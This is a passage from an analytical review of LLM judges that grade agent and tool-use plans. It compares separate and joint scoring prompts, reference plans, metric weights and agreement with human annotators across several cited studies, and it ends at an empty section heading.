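Separate calls also lose fewer judgments when requests fail. DeepSeek had nine failures with separate calls and lost nine judgments. It had only five with joint calls but lost 24 judgments, because each failure affected every criterion for that text. Being able to rerun one metric at a time is worth a few dollars, so cost is seldom a good reason to choose a joint prompt. Cost matters more when a judge scores millions of answers, for example as a reward signal in training.

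### Specialized judges for agents

The closest case to plan grading is *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, which tested separate judges for an agent's goals, plans and actions. The test set has 59 records of a web-research agent, in which experts had marked 281 errors. Human annotators checked whether the specialized judges had caught each error and pointed to the right place in the record. The researchers compared the results with those of a single judge that came with the benchmark.

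| | Single judge | Single judge with a description of the agent | Specialized judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 53.7% | 54.8% | 95.0% |
| Errors located | 31.0% | 49.1% | 85.8% |

The single judge did worst on minor errors, finding less than 30% of them, while the specialized judges found about 81%. The specialized judges also caught all 129 errors that the experts rated high-impact. The researchers conclude that a judge with one narrow task can focus on subtle faults that a general judge misses.

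That is plausible, but the two designs differed in much more than the number of calls. Each specialized judge had a definition of its metric, instructions written for this agent, and one or two worked examples from similar records. The single judge had the benchmark's own prompt, which asked it to find, locate and classify errors. Giving the single judge a description of the agent removed one of these differences and greatly improved how well it located errors, but it still lacked the examples and the detailed definitions.

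The specialized judges also had more chances to catch each error, because an error fell under two of their metrics on average. But extra judges also raise false alarms. The experts had marked an error of the same kind in only 37% of the cases the plan-quality judge flagged, and in 52% of those the plan-adherence judge flagged. The researchers believe that many of the other flags were real errors that the experts had missed. They don't give the same figure for the single judge, so we can't tell how much of the gain in coverage came from flagging more.

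A second experiment in the same study shows how much the wording of prompts matters. The researchers kept the specialized judges separate and changed only their prompts. An automated grader then measured the share of known errors each judge caught.

| Judge and task | General definition only | With handwritten instructions and examples | With automatically optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan quality, web research | 33.3% | 52.4% | 76.2% |
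| Logical consistency, web research | 57.9% | 83.6% | 88.8% |
| Tool calling, coding | 70.8% | 55.5% | 84.7% |

On the coding records, the handwritten instructions made the tool-calling judge worse, so more guidance doesn't always help. The plan-quality row is based on only 14 errors. But the web-research records contained 140 errors for the logical-consistency judge to find, and better wording alone raised its score by 31 points without changing the number of calls. That increase is close to the whole gap in the contact-center study.

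The researchers also compared the specialized judges' scores with human scores on a three-level scale. The judges matched people 73.1% of the time on average, ranging from 88.1% for logical consistency to 35.6% for efficiency. On 17 records from Snowflake's own data agent, two of the judges averaged 82.3% agreement. There is no such figure for the single judge, so the study can't show whether separate judges agree with people more often.

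The efficiency judge caught 93% of the errors in its category, but its scores seldom matched the human ones. The researchers suspect that it also took off marks for faults unrelated to efficiency. If so, a judge can still confuse criteria even when it has only one to apply.

*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) also compares separate criteria with a single verdict, this time for search results. A model graded how well a passage answers a query on exactness, topicality, coverage and contextual fit, with a separate prompt for each. A fifth prompt combined the four grades into one relevance score. The resulting rankings of search systems were closer to the human rankings than those from direct grading in one prompt. But the direct-grading prompt did not include the four criteria, so the gain could come from naming them, from the extra calls or from both.

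### Why the gap for plans is so much larger

The size of the advantage depends heavily on whether the researchers kept the wording of the criteria the same:

| Comparison | Same wording in both designs? | Advantage of separate scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Nathan and colleagues, tool-use plans | Probably not | About 34 points of ranking agreement |
| *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, agent records | No | 40 points more errors found |
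| *Multi-Crit*, answers about images | Yes | From −3 to +7 points of accuracy |
| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, nine sets of texts | Yes | From −6 to +5 points of accuracy |
| Peng and colleagues, research reports | Yes | Small, in either direction |
| Peng and colleagues, coding records | Yes | Often more than 10 points |

These measures aren't interchangeable, but the two large gains both come from studies that also gave the separate judges better instructions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* argues that restructuring a prompt in effect creates a new measuring instrument, which needs its own reliability test. On that view, the contact-center study compared two different instruments.

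The labels explain less than they might seem to, because the *Multi-Crit* annotators also judged one criterion at a time and the gap in that study was small.

Ties are a better explanation. The *Multi-Crit* judges always had to pick a winner, and a slight halo effect changes the winner only when the two answers are close. When people ranked two plans as equal, even a very slight halo effect would count as an error under a strict measure of agreement. The same halo effect could therefore lower a judge's agreement by a few points on *Multi-Crit* and by dozens on the plans.

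The age of the model may also matter. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models in the *Multi-Crit* test, lost the most from joint prompting, while GPT-5 gained. The three judges from 2026 were about equally accurate in both designs. Claude Sonnet 4, the contact-center judge, is older than those three. But even GPT-4o lost less than seven points of accuracy, so age alone can't explain a gap of 34 points.

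Plans still differ from the other tasks in ways that favor separate calls. Their metrics are less closely related than essay traits, some require opposite assumptions, and most involve checking every step. A real advantage of about ten points, like the one Peng and colleagues found on coding records, wouldn't be surprising. An advantage of 34 points from separation alone would be far larger than in any comparison that kept the wording fixed. Detailed rules, worked examples and a scoring method that produces ties probably account for most of the 34 points.

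## Which metrics still fall short, and how much a reference plan helps

Claude Sonnet 4 agrees with the annotators much more often on some metrics than on others, even with a separate call for each metric and a reference plan for comparison. Nathan and colleagues also ran this version of the test with GPT-5. The table gives the separate evaluators' triplet ranking agreement in percent, with metrics ordered by Sonnet 4's best results.

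| Metric | Sonnet 4, no reference | Sonnet 4, with reference | Gain from reference | GPT-5, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 96.00 | 97.30 | 1.3 | 93.38 |
| Tool-usage completeness | 60.13 | 94.12 | 34.0 | 94.12 |
| Format | 93.46 | 94.02 | 0.6 | 99.23 |
| Redundancy | 85.63 | 88.85 | 3.2 | 90.82 |
| Query adherence | 75.82 | 85.42 | 9.6 | 87.38 |
| Tool-prompt alignment | 65.36 | 81.29 | 15.9 | 77.37 |
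| Step executability | 72.55 | 79.43 | 6.9 | 65.70 |

The same four metrics rank lowest for both judges, in the same order. GPT-5 averages 86.9, close to Sonnet 4's 88.6, but scores almost 14 points lower on step executability. The two weakest metrics depend on what the tools can do, which the plan's text doesn't fully describe.

The paper's appendix on the choice of judge contradicts the results table. According to the appendix, Sonnet 4 exceeds 80% on every metric and 90% on redundancy, but the table lists 79.43% for step executability and 88.85% for redundancy.

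The judge's weakness on alignment also affects one of the study's main conclusions, that planning models are especially poor at matching tools to instructions. When the planning prompt included no example lineages, the 14 models averaged 69% of the available points for alignment, their lowest score on any metric. But the judge disagrees with the annotators on alignment about one time in five, so its mistakes may account for some of the lost points.

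### Where the reference plan helps

Completeness accounts for almost half of the reference plan's total benefit across the seven metrics, and alignment for more than a fifth.

Completeness gains so much because the reference plan contains the answer. With the plan, the judge only has to look for a pair of steps. Without it, the judge must decide whether the database and the transcripts both hold something useful, which depends on what the company stores. Nobody could infer from the refund question, for example, that the database has a "call driver" field. The 94% therefore measures how well a judge can look up the answer, and 60% is the relevant figure for a live question with no reference plan.

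For alignment, the judge can use the reference plan as a worked example. If a candidate plan uses T2S to find changes of sentiment and the reference plan uses RAG, the judge can see the mistake without knowing much about either tool. But if the candidate divides the work differently, the reference plan may have no step that corresponds to the doubtful one, and the judge then has only the tool descriptions to rely on.

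The reference plan helps the evaluator judge query adherence by showing what a full answer contains. For example, the evaluator can more easily notice that the third unresolved-calls plan lacks a comparison when the reference plan has one.

The reference plan makes little difference on dependency and format, because the judge can check both from the candidate plan alone. The published prompts for these two metrics and for redundancy don't include the reference plan. If the prompts were the same in both conditions, the differences of 0.6 to 3.2 points on these three metrics are random variation between runs, which can occur even at temperature 0. The gain of 6.9 points on step executability is only about twice the largest of these differences, so it's weak evidence that the reference plan helps there. Some of the gain on the other metrics may come from the judge matching text to the reference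 plan, which was one of the three plans in each test.

### Why step executability is the hardest to judge

Whether an instruction is too complex for one call depends on how the tool behaves when it runs. The judge has no record of timeouts or incomplete answers, so it relies on the trigger-phrase limit and the one-question rule.

The annotators didn't run the steps either, so the 79% is agreement between two predictions, which could both be wrong about the same step. Nathan and colleagues don't report testing whether T2S steps with four trigger phrases fail more often than steps with three.

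The study also uses two definitions of "too complex". The executability evaluator allows a T2S step up to three trigger phrases. The automated reviewer in the revision loop is stricter. Under its rule, a T2S step may be too complex if it requests more than one thing, and any step that can sensibly be split should be. The final plan for the unresolved-calls question follows the stricter rule by fetching scores for resolution procedures and professionalism in separate steps, although a single instruction for both would contain only two trigger phrases.

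This could lower agreement even if the evaluator made no mistakes. The annotators built the lineages by hand using the reviewer's categories, then ranked the plans on executability. An annotator who had just split a step with two trigger phrases might rank the new plan higher, while an evaluator that counted phrases would call the plans equal. GPT-5 may have scored low because it applied the written limit more literally than Sonnet 4, but the paper has no data on this.

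In a separate test of the automated reviewer, which used GPT-4o, the reviewer and the annotators tagged 400 steps from the validation queries. F1 again combines recall and precision, but for tags instead of steps.

| Tag | Annotators' tags | Found by reviewer | Reviewer's false alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated detail | 74 | 66 | 5 | 0.91 |
| Incorrect prompt | 68 | 61 | 5 | 0.91 |
| Incorrect tool | 66 | 55 | 7 | 0.86 |
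| Multi-tool prompt | 56 | 50 | 18 | 0.81 |
| Complex prompt | 70 | 53 | 10 | 0.80 |
| No change | 66 | 51 | 19 | 0.75 |

Of the five faults, complexity has the lowest F1, and the reviewer missed 17 of the 70 steps that annotators considered too complex. The reviewer used the stricter definition here, so the conflict between definitions can't be the only problem. For "multi-tool prompt", which marks a step that both T2S and RAG could do, the reviewer found most of the steps but raised 18 false alarms. It had no reference plan, so it faced the same difficulty as the completeness judge without one.

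"No change" has the lowest F1. The reviewer judged 70 steps sound, but the annotators had found a fault in 19 of them.

The reviewer was fairly good at spotting wrong tools, even though alignment is the second-weakest metric. This may be because the plans differed. Most of the 400 steps had a fault, and a wrong tool in a first draft can be obvious. The ranking test uses the three best plans in each lineage, which have few obvious errors left, and many of them should tie.

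Unjustified deductions are especially harmful in a test with many ties, because they can turn a tie into a false difference. For example, under the written rules, the first refund plan should tie with the final one on both alignment and executability, but the judge's unexplained deductions from the first plan make the final one look better on both metrics.

### The wording error that the evaluators missed

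The automated revision loop never changed "interactions" to "calls" in the refund plan, so an annotator made the change. The paper lists two sets of scores for the final plan, one with the loop's output and one with the annotators' version, and both sets total 100. The overall judge's scores were 98 and 100, which suggests that the first set belongs to the uncorrected plan.

If so, all seven evaluators gave full marks to a plan containing the wrong word. Under the study's rules, query adherence should have scored 0.5 instead of 1, which would have made the total 92.5.

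The definition of query adherence includes choosing correctly between "calls" and "interactions", but the evaluator's prompt mentions the distinction only in its note on interchangeable field names. The prompt has no instruction to lower the score for this error, and a judge could easily treat calls and interactions themselves as interchangeable too. It would be safer to add a direct rule that the score can't exceed 0.5 if the question is about calls and the plan fetches all interactions.

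The automated reviewer had little chance of catching the error, because it doesn't receive the user's question and so can't tell whether "interactions" is wrong. Nathan and colleagues left the question out after finding that this made the reviewer more consistent. Yet the reviewer's prompt gives this mistake as an example of an incorrect instruction. The model that edits the plan receives the question, but it is meant to fix the faults that the reviewer reports.

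### Whether two judges rank planning models alike

A developer choosing a planning model needs to know whether a different judge would favor the same models. To test this, Nathan and colleagues had Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 each score 700 plans, one from each of the 14 models for each of 50 test queries. They compared the resulting rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

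The correlation was 0.84 for dependency, 0.79 for query adherence and 0.60 for the total score. The researchers call the total-score correlation strong, but with only 14 models its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.86. The lowest correlation, apparently for tool-usage completeness, was 0.35, which is compatible with no relationship.

Even so, both judges matched the annotators on 94.12% of completeness comparisons. A plan can lose points only on questions whose reference plan pairs the two tools, and the published averages for the full test set suggest that there are few of those, which could explain the high agreement. Of the 28 averages, one for each model with each of two planning prompts, 22 are multiples of 1/82 of the maximum score, to the precision given. Only two or three would be by chance. That would happen if each average covered 82 queries marked pass or fail,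 or 41 queries with half marks allowed.

A sample of 50 queries would contain fewer still. If ten of them counted, one changed verdict could move a model's average by a point out of 10. On the full test set, with no lineages in the planning prompt, 12 of the 14 models were within 2.5 points of one another, so a few changed verdicts could reorder most of the list.

There is a worse problem with completeness. With that planning prompt, the highest score, 8.84 out of 10, went to Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model in the study and the one with the lowest total score. The next smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, came second. The likely reason is the rule that lets a plan omit both paired steps without penalty, which favors weak models that ignore whole sub-tasks. **A judge can apply this rule correctly, agree with annotators who also apply it, and still reward bad plans.**

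### Where judges of tool calls go wrong

Verma and colleagues tested judges with and without a reference on a different kind of plan. Six models graded the tool calls that five models had proposed, and GPT-5.4 was in both groups. The researchers compared the judges' scores with scores from their own formulas. They used a joint prompt, so the study didn't test separate evaluators.

The table gives the six judges' average percentage match with the formulas, with the lowest and highest judges' figures in parentheses. A score that differs from the formula's by half a point counts as a 50% match.

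| Metric | No reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| Query coverage | 91.2 (89.5–92.3) | 93.3 (92.5–94.0) |
| Parameter structure | 89.4 (88.2–89.9) | 89.1 (86.5–90.0) |
| Tool selection | 82.8 (81.7–84.7) | 83.5 (70.7–88.7) |
| Sequence accuracy | 80.0 (79.4–80.7) | 78.1 (64.2–86.4) |

Call order is the weakest metric here, whereas dependency is the strongest in the contact-center study. Contact-center plans state their dependencies explicitly, and independent steps can come in any order. Sequence accuracy, by contrast, requires each tool to be in the same position as in the reference plan.

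For example, a user asks whether a purchase looks unusual, and the reference plan checks its timing, then its amount, then combines the results. A model swapped the first two calls. The formula gave its plan 0.33 and the judge, QwQ-32B, gave it 1, which seems better because those two calls don't depend on each other.

However, annotators agreed with the formula's sequence score on 117 of 120 difficult tasks. This may overstate their support, because they saw the score before deciding and only one person checked each task. They accepted the score for parameter structure on only 99 tasks, mainly because the formula penalizes extra arguments that the tool allows.

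On average, the reference plan made little difference to agreement with human annotators on any metric, but it helped some judges and hurt others. Overall agreement fell by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 for GPT-5.4, and rose for QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. Most of the decline was in sequence accuracy, where Gemini's agreement fell from 80.4% to 64.2%.

Verma and colleagues think these judges rely too heavily on the reference and stop checking the plan independently. In one of their examples, a tool needed a predicted trend that no earlier step had produced. Gemini identified the missing input when it judged the plan without the reference, but with the reference it gave full marks for sequence on the grounds that the two tools were independent. A contact-center judge that made this mistake would miss a broken dependency.

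The researchers also gave judges a reference from the wrong task. On difficult tasks, Gemini's agreement was 78.9% with either the right or the wrong reference, and 84.6% with none. They take this as proof that Gemini anchors on any reference it receives. But the published prompt without a reference also has stronger instructions to be lenient, such as accepting any tool that could plausibly help. A judge that ignored the reference would score the same with a right or wrong one, and could still score differently without one because of the change in wording, so the test doesn't separate the two effects.

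A more detailed rubric helped in most cases. The researchers compared their full rubric with a short prompt that named the four metrics but didn't define them. When Qwen3-32B judged the output of Llama 3.3 70B, the full rubric raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points, depending on task difficulty. When QwQ-32B judged a weaker model, SmolLM3-3B, the full rubric raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones.

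Both prompts used a single call, so comparing them comes close to testing short definitions against full rules, which the contact-center study did not do. The gains are much smaller than that study's 34-point gap between joint and separate scoring. But tool names and argument names need less explanation than the contact-center rules, and the short prompt also let the judge choose any score from 0 to 1.

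Scoring each metric in a separate call doesn't make up for a weak judge. The researchers also tested Prometheus 2, an older model trained specifically to grade text, which can score only one metric at a time. Its overall agreement with human annotators was 20 to 30 points lower than that of the six main judges.

### Remedies for the weak metrics

Two easy remedies did little in tests by Verma and colleagues. Letting QwQ-32B reason before it answered changed agreement by at most 0.3 points, and combining all six judges did no better than using the best one. Remedies that address gaps in the judge's information about each metric are more promising.

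| Metric | Remedy | Tested on contact-center plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Step executability | Run steps and set the complexity limit from the failures | No |
| Tool-prompt alignment | Reference plan | Yes, 16 points better |
| Tool-prompt alignment | List of the fields and tasks each tool can handle | No |
| Query adherence | Reference plan | Yes, 10 points better |
| Query adherence | Code that flags mismatched terms, then human review | Human review caught the refund error, but the code is untested |
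| Tool-usage completeness | Reference plan | Yes, 34 points better |
| Tool-usage completeness | Penalty for omitting both paired steps | No |

A developer could test T2S simply by running instructions with one to six trigger phrases, recording which ones time out, and setting the limit where failures become common. Testing RAG would require a person or another judge to check whether each answer covered the whole instruction. Nathan and colleagues already have a system that can run the plans, which they used to compare final answers on 200 questions. If they kept logs of each step, they could check the three-phrase limit without new runs.

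Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, ran the steps of plans for 104 tasks on live websites. Their results suggest that splitting a step often helps, but not always. Splitting turned a step that the agent couldn't complete into steps that it could in 68% of cases with plans in ordinary language and 73% with plans in a formal planning language. But splitting an already compact step could make it harder to carry out. The contact-center metric doesn't penalize splitting too far, so an execution test should include short steps as well as long ones.

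The web study also gives a reason not to use a reference plan in place of an execution test. When the agents revised their plans after trying a task once, the new plans were less like the human ones, but the agents completed more of the steps in them. For plans in ordinary language, the share of human steps with a direct match fell from 60.6% to 56.1%.

A run can also fail for reasons other than the plan. GPT-5 nano, the main model in the study, completed every step on only 38.5% of tasks, even with plans based on experts' annotations. Aghzal and colleagues also relied on an LLM judge to decide whether a step had succeeded. A database timeout is easier to measure, but the developer should repeat the run in case the data warehouse was busy.

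Even without a reference plan, a list of what the database stores could help the judge with two metrics. For alignment, the list could include explicit limits such as "one sentiment tag per call". For completeness on live questions, it could show which topics appear in both the database and the transcripts.

Code could also catch the error in the refund plan by flagging any plan that fetches "interactions" when the question mentions only calls. A person could then decide whether the difference matters. Human reviewers should also check some of the plans that pass, because the automated reviewer was wrong about 19 of the 70 steps it approved, and a team that looked only at flagged plans would miss those mistakes.

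## Combining the metric scores and checking them against an overall verdict

Seven scores show where a plan fails, but a developer choosing between two plans or two planning models usually wants one number. Nathan and colleagues add up the metric scores to get one, and they separately ask the overall judge for a single label. The two methods rank the same planning models quite differently.

### From seven scores to a total

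A plan's total is a weighted sum:

total(P) = w₁s₁(P) + w₂s₂(P) + … + w₇s₇(P)

Each s is the plan's score on one metric, from 0 to 1, and each w is the most points that metric can contribute. The researchers themselves chose to give a combined 70 points to four "effectiveness" metrics, which cover whether the plan would work: tool-prompt alignment, format, step executability and query adherence. They gave the other 30 to three "efficiency" metrics: dependency, redundancy and tool-usage completeness.

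The lineages guide the division within each group. For every validation query, the best plan should outscore the second-best, and the second-best should outscore the third-best, by at least some margin γ:

total(best) ≥ total(second-best) + γ

total(second-best) ≥ total(third-best) + γ

Finding the weights that maximize γ is a linear program, a problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Only the weighted totals have to follow the order of the lineage, so a revision may lower one metric if it raises others enough.

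In the refund lineage, for example, under a strict reading of the rules, changing "interactions" to "calls" raises query adherence from 0.5 to 1, and adding the second source raises completeness from 0.5 to 1. No other score changes, so the two gaps are half the weight of query adherence and half the weight of completeness. For this lineage alone, the best solution gives all 30 efficiency points to completeness and at least 30 points to query adherence, for a margin of 15. Other lineages involve other faults, so the final weights have to be a compromise.

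The method has a weakness, because γ can't exceed the smallest gap in any lineage. If the query-adherence evaluator misses the word "interactions", the first two refund plans get identical scores on all seven metrics, and no weights can separate them. One such pair holds γ at zero for the whole data set. The researchers describe a version that allows some violations at a penalty, but in practice they used a simpler search, trying many combinations of weights and keeping the one that ordered the most pairs correctly. They used the median gap to break ties, then rounded the weights.

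| Group | Metric | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Tool-prompt alignment | 20 |
| Effectiveness | Format | 20 |
| Effectiveness | Step executability | 15 |
| Effectiveness | Query adherence | 15 |
| Efficiency | Dependency | 10 |
| Efficiency | Redundancy | 10 |
| Efficiency | Tool-usage completeness | 10 |

These weights, which the researchers call "learned", are as close to equal within each group as multiples of 5 allow. An equal split would be 17.5 points for each effectiveness metric and 10 for each efficiency metric. After rounding, the only remaining result of the search is which two effectiveness metrics got 20 points and which two got 15. The paper doesn't give the unrounded weights or how many pairs they ordered correctly.

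### When the weights decide the order

Suppose two models each write a four-step plan for the same question. Plan X assigns one step to a tool that can't do it, and another step contains a malformed placeholder. Plan Y uses suitable tools and correct placeholders, but it has an unnecessary dependency, repeats a condition that an earlier step already applied, and uses only one of two useful sources.

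| | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with a fault | 1 for alignment, 1 for format | 1 each for dependency, redundancy and completeness |
| Total with the study's weights | 90.0 | 92.5 |
| Total with seven equal weights | 92.9 | 89.3 |

The study's weights rank Y above X, which is probably right, since X may not run at all. Equal weights reverse the order because X has two faults and Y has three.

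Even with the better weights, X gets 90 points for a plan that could fail. A sum lets good scores make up for a bad one, whatever the weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) distinguishes weighting, which sets how much each criterion counts, from aggregation, which sets how the scores are mapped and combined. For faults that stop a plan from running, a developer needs to change the aggregation, for example by giving a total of zero to any plan that a JSON parser rejects.

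Fine adjustments to the weights probably matter less than the quality of the metric scores. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept a rubric's criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only how they were weighted and combined. None of the alternatives gave a consistent improvement.

A metric's weight also determines how much an unreliable evaluator can distort the total. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) criticizes equal weighting because it gives an uncertain judgment as much influence as a confident one. The contact-center weights are worse because they give a combined 35 points to alignment and executability, where the judge agrees least with people, and only 10 to dependency, where it agrees 97% of the time. In *Autorubric* (2026), which compared two judge models on research reports, the judges agreed on 74% of the least important criteria and about 81% of the others,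 so the verdicts they disagreed on most counted least. Improving the alignment evaluator would be better than cutting its weight, which would make the contact-center total steadier but hide a fault that can ruin a plan.

### How much the ranking depends on the weights

Nathan and colleagues tested whether other weights would change their ranking of the 14 planning models, with and without example lineages in the planning prompt.

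| Alternative weights | Rank correlation, with lineages | Rank correlation, without lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Seven equal weights | 0.934 | 0.894 |
| Ten random sets, median | 0.890 | 0.842 |
| Ten random sets, worst | 0.736 | 0.503 |

All the random sets keep the 70:30 split that the researchers chose themselves, so they don't test that choice. Ten sets are also too few to show how bad the worst case could be.

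The equal-weight test changed more than the weights. Without lineages, GPT-4o's seven published metric averages have a plain mean of 84.3%, but its published equal-weight score is 74.9. The published scores are consistent with giving every plan zero for completeness on the roughly four in five questions where that metric doesn't apply. Applying equal weights to the metric averages instead gives correlations of 0.97 and 0.95, so the ranking holds up better under equal weights than the researchers reported.

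A high correlation over all 14 models is easy to get, though, because some of them are much weaker than the rest. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that, in tests of search systems, including systems of very different quality can inflate the correlation even if a judge can't tell the best ones apart. Without lineages, the top eight planners are within 2.3 points of one another, and the correlation between the study's ranking of those eight and the corrected equal-weight ranking is 0.71. In the corrected ranking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls from first to fifth and GPT-4o ranks first. The weights can therefore change which model comes first, though they barely affect the conclusion that Llama 3.2 1B is a poor planner.

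The weights matter most for the totals of models with uneven scores. As a planner, Claude Sonnet 4 scores highest on alignment and second-lowest on format, and its total ranges from 58 to 82 across the ten random sets of weights.

### How the overall judge counts matching steps

The overall judge avoids weights by comparing the candidate with the reference plan step by step and converting F1 into one of seven labels. If the candidate has a steps, the reference has b, and m of them match, then

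F1 = 2m / (a + b)

Two steps match only if they have the same tool, format, placeholders and dependencies, and their instructions have the same intent, even if the wording differs. If the candidate does in one step what the reference does in several, that step doesn't match.

On short plans, F1 can take only a few values. With a four-step reference, a candidate that is perfect except for one missing step gets 86%, and one with an extra step gets 89%, so both are rated "Very Good". A four-step candidate with one wrong step gets exactly 75%, which is only "Acceptable" because "Good" requires more than 75%. The plans in the top tier ("Very Good" or "Extremely Good") are therefore near-copies of the reference.

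The effect is clearest on the simplest questions. Some reference plans have no dependencies, such as a single database call for last week's average call duration. If a planner adds a step to write up the result, F1 drops to 67%. Without lineages in the planning prompt, an average of 6% of the 14 models' plans reached the top tier on these questions, compared with 28% on questions with one layer of dependencies. The average metric totals for the two groups of questions were nearly the same, at 77 and 80 respectively.

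A judge that compared placeholders literally would also reject equivalent steps if their numbering differed. For example, if a candidate plan splits its first step in two, every later step gets a new number, and so do the placeholders that refer to it.

The prompt also mistakenly defines F1 in the same words as recall (m / b). For the two-step refund plan with the corrected wording, recall is 50% and F1 is 67%, so the mistake could lower the label from "Acceptable" to "Bad". As with the metric scores, it would be safer to do the arithmetic in code.

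### Validating the overall judge

To validate this judge, human annotators labeled one plan for each of the 80 validation queries, comparing the second-last plan in the lineage with the last. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same label as the annotators for 73 plans and GPT-5 for 72. Their F1 scores, which here measure agreement on labels rather than matching steps, averaged 0.92 and 0.88 over the seven labels. The one-plan difference is too small to favor either model.

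Two annotators working independently agreed on 86.4% of the labels, with a weighted kappa of 0.74. Weighted kappa counts close labels, such as "Good" and "Very Good", as partial agreement.

*Judging the Judges* (2024) found that raw percentage agreement barely distinguished good judges from worse ones, and recommended also reporting a chance-corrected measure. Given the labels that people and Sonnet 4 used, they would agree on about 16% of the plans by chance. Correcting for this gives Sonnet 4 an unweighted kappa of about 0.90, which is high.

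The annotators' instructions made agreement easier because they used the same definitions of precision and recall as the judge, and the same F1 thresholds. The result shows that the judge can count matching steps much as people do, but not that people who hadn't seen the thresholds would consider a "Very Good" plan very good. Each plan in the test was one revision away from the best version, yet the annotators had to call 32 of the 80 "Bad" or worse.

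Sonnet 4's few mistakes were also more serious than the average suggests. The judge put 24 plans in the top tier, but the published counts for each label imply that people rated four or five of them "Acceptable" or lower, at least two levels below the judge's label. A team that accepted every top-tier plan without checking would accept these too.

The overall judge's 91% agreement with human annotators can't be compared with the separate evaluators' average triplet ranking agreement of 89%. A guess is much less likely to pick the right label out of seven than to rank three often-tied plans correctly. The annotators' tasks also differed, since one required counting matches and the other required applying seven separate rules.

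A fair comparison would give both methods the same task. According to the appendix, people ranked each set of three plans overall as well as by metric. Nathan and colleagues could have checked how often the metric total and the overall judge each reproduced the overall ranking, but they don't report this. The test would need to leave out the reference plan, because the overall judge would rate it a perfect match.

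### Two rankings of the same planning models

When the planning prompt contains no lineages, OpenAI's o3-mini ranks first of the 14 planners according to the overall judge but second-to-last by metric total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest total but ties for seventh in the share of plans in the top tier.

| | o3-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier (%) | 49.75 | 41.12 | 19.80 |
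| "Good" or better (%) | 65.99 | 57.87 | 39.09 |
| "Acceptable" or better (%) | 80.20 | 82.74 | 69.04 |
| Metric total (of 100) | 74.06 | 82.82 | 83.33 |
| Format (of 20) | 12.28 | 15.97 | 17.36 |
| Tool-prompt alignment (of 20) | 14.89 | 14.60 | 15.48 |
| Step executability (of 15) | 10.56 | 12.84 | 11.46 |
| Query adherence (of 15) | 13.09 | 12.78 | 13.37 |
| Dependency (of 10) | 9.06 | 9.75 | 9.63 |
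| Redundancy (of 10) | 9.42 | 8.59 | 9.08 |
| Tool-usage completeness (of 10) | 4.76 | 8.29 | 6.95 |

The two methods' published scores have a rank correlation of 0.44 across all 14 models, or 0.73 without o3-mini. With lineages in the prompt, the correlation is 0.55. The researchers test agreement across different weights and judge models, but not between their two main methods.

Some of the disagreement could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.44 over 14 models runs from about −0.1 to 0.8. The top-tier shares are all multiples of 1/197, so they probably come from 197 plans per model rather than the stated 500, which makes them less precise. With 197 plans per model, o3-mini's lead over GPT-4o in top-tier share is within the margin of error. GPT-4o also has a larger share of plans rated "Acceptable" or better.

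*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had a similar problem when it compared five LLM judges' rankings of nine systems with a human ranking. The correlation (Kendall's tau) ranged from 0.167 to 0.889, but every result was compatible with random mistakes. Rankings of so few systems can't show whether a judge is biased or just noisy, so it helps to examine the data used to produce them.

The different rankings probably don't come from the methods summarizing plans differently. o3-mini is ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at every cutoff in the table, so averaging the overall judge's labels would still put o3-mini ahead. The choice of summary could matter for a model that wrote perfect plans half the time and terrible ones otherwise, because it would have a large top tier and a mediocre average.

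The metric scores give a better explanation. The next table shows how far apart the models score on each metric, excluding Llama 3.2 1B, which is far behind on most metrics. It also shows how closely each metric's ranking of all 14 models matches their ranking by top-tier share.

| Metric | Maximum points | Gap between highest and lowest model | Rank correlation with top-tier share |
|---|---|---|---|
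| Tool-prompt alignment | 20 | 5.9 | 0.78 |
| Query adherence | 15 | 1.7 | 0.72 |
| Dependency | 10 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Redundancy | 10 | 1.7 | 0.39 |
| Step executability | 15 | 3.6 | 0.13 |
| Format | 20 | 7.0 | −0.01 |
| Tool-usage completeness | 10 | 4.9 | −0.22 |

The overall judge favors models that choose suitable tools, answer the question (query adherence) and connect the steps correctly (dependency). Those three metrics carry 45 points, but the models' scores for query adherence and dependency are too similar to affect the ranking much. Format, executability and completeness also carry 45 points, and the models' scores for them differ much more. The ranking by metric total therefore depends heavily on three metrics that are almost unrelated to the overall verdict.

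Format contributes more than any other metric to the difference between the two rankings. It accounts for more than half of the 9.3-point gap between o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Removing format from the total raises the correlation between the two methods from 0.44 to 0.67 and lifts Claude Sonnet 4 from ninth place to second. This is odd, because the overall judge is also supposed to check format and reject steps with the wrong placeholders. The judge may overlook small faults that the format evaluator counts, such as a missing (query) placeholder.

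Completeness has too much influence for a different reason. It seems to apply to only about 41 of the 197 questions, but its average on those questions still counts for 10 points in the total. If the other questions earned full marks, as the evaluator's prompt requires, o3-mini would trail GPT-4o on completeness by 0.7 points instead of 3.5, and would rank 11th instead of 13th.

The methods also differ on good plans that don't resemble the reference, since a plan that solves the problem another way can satisfy all seven rubrics but match few of the reference's steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may often produce such plans, which would fit its high total and small top tier, but the published scores can't confirm this. Nobody has ranked the planners by hand either, so there is no independent way to tell which method places o3-mini correctly.

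### Whether better plans lead to better answers

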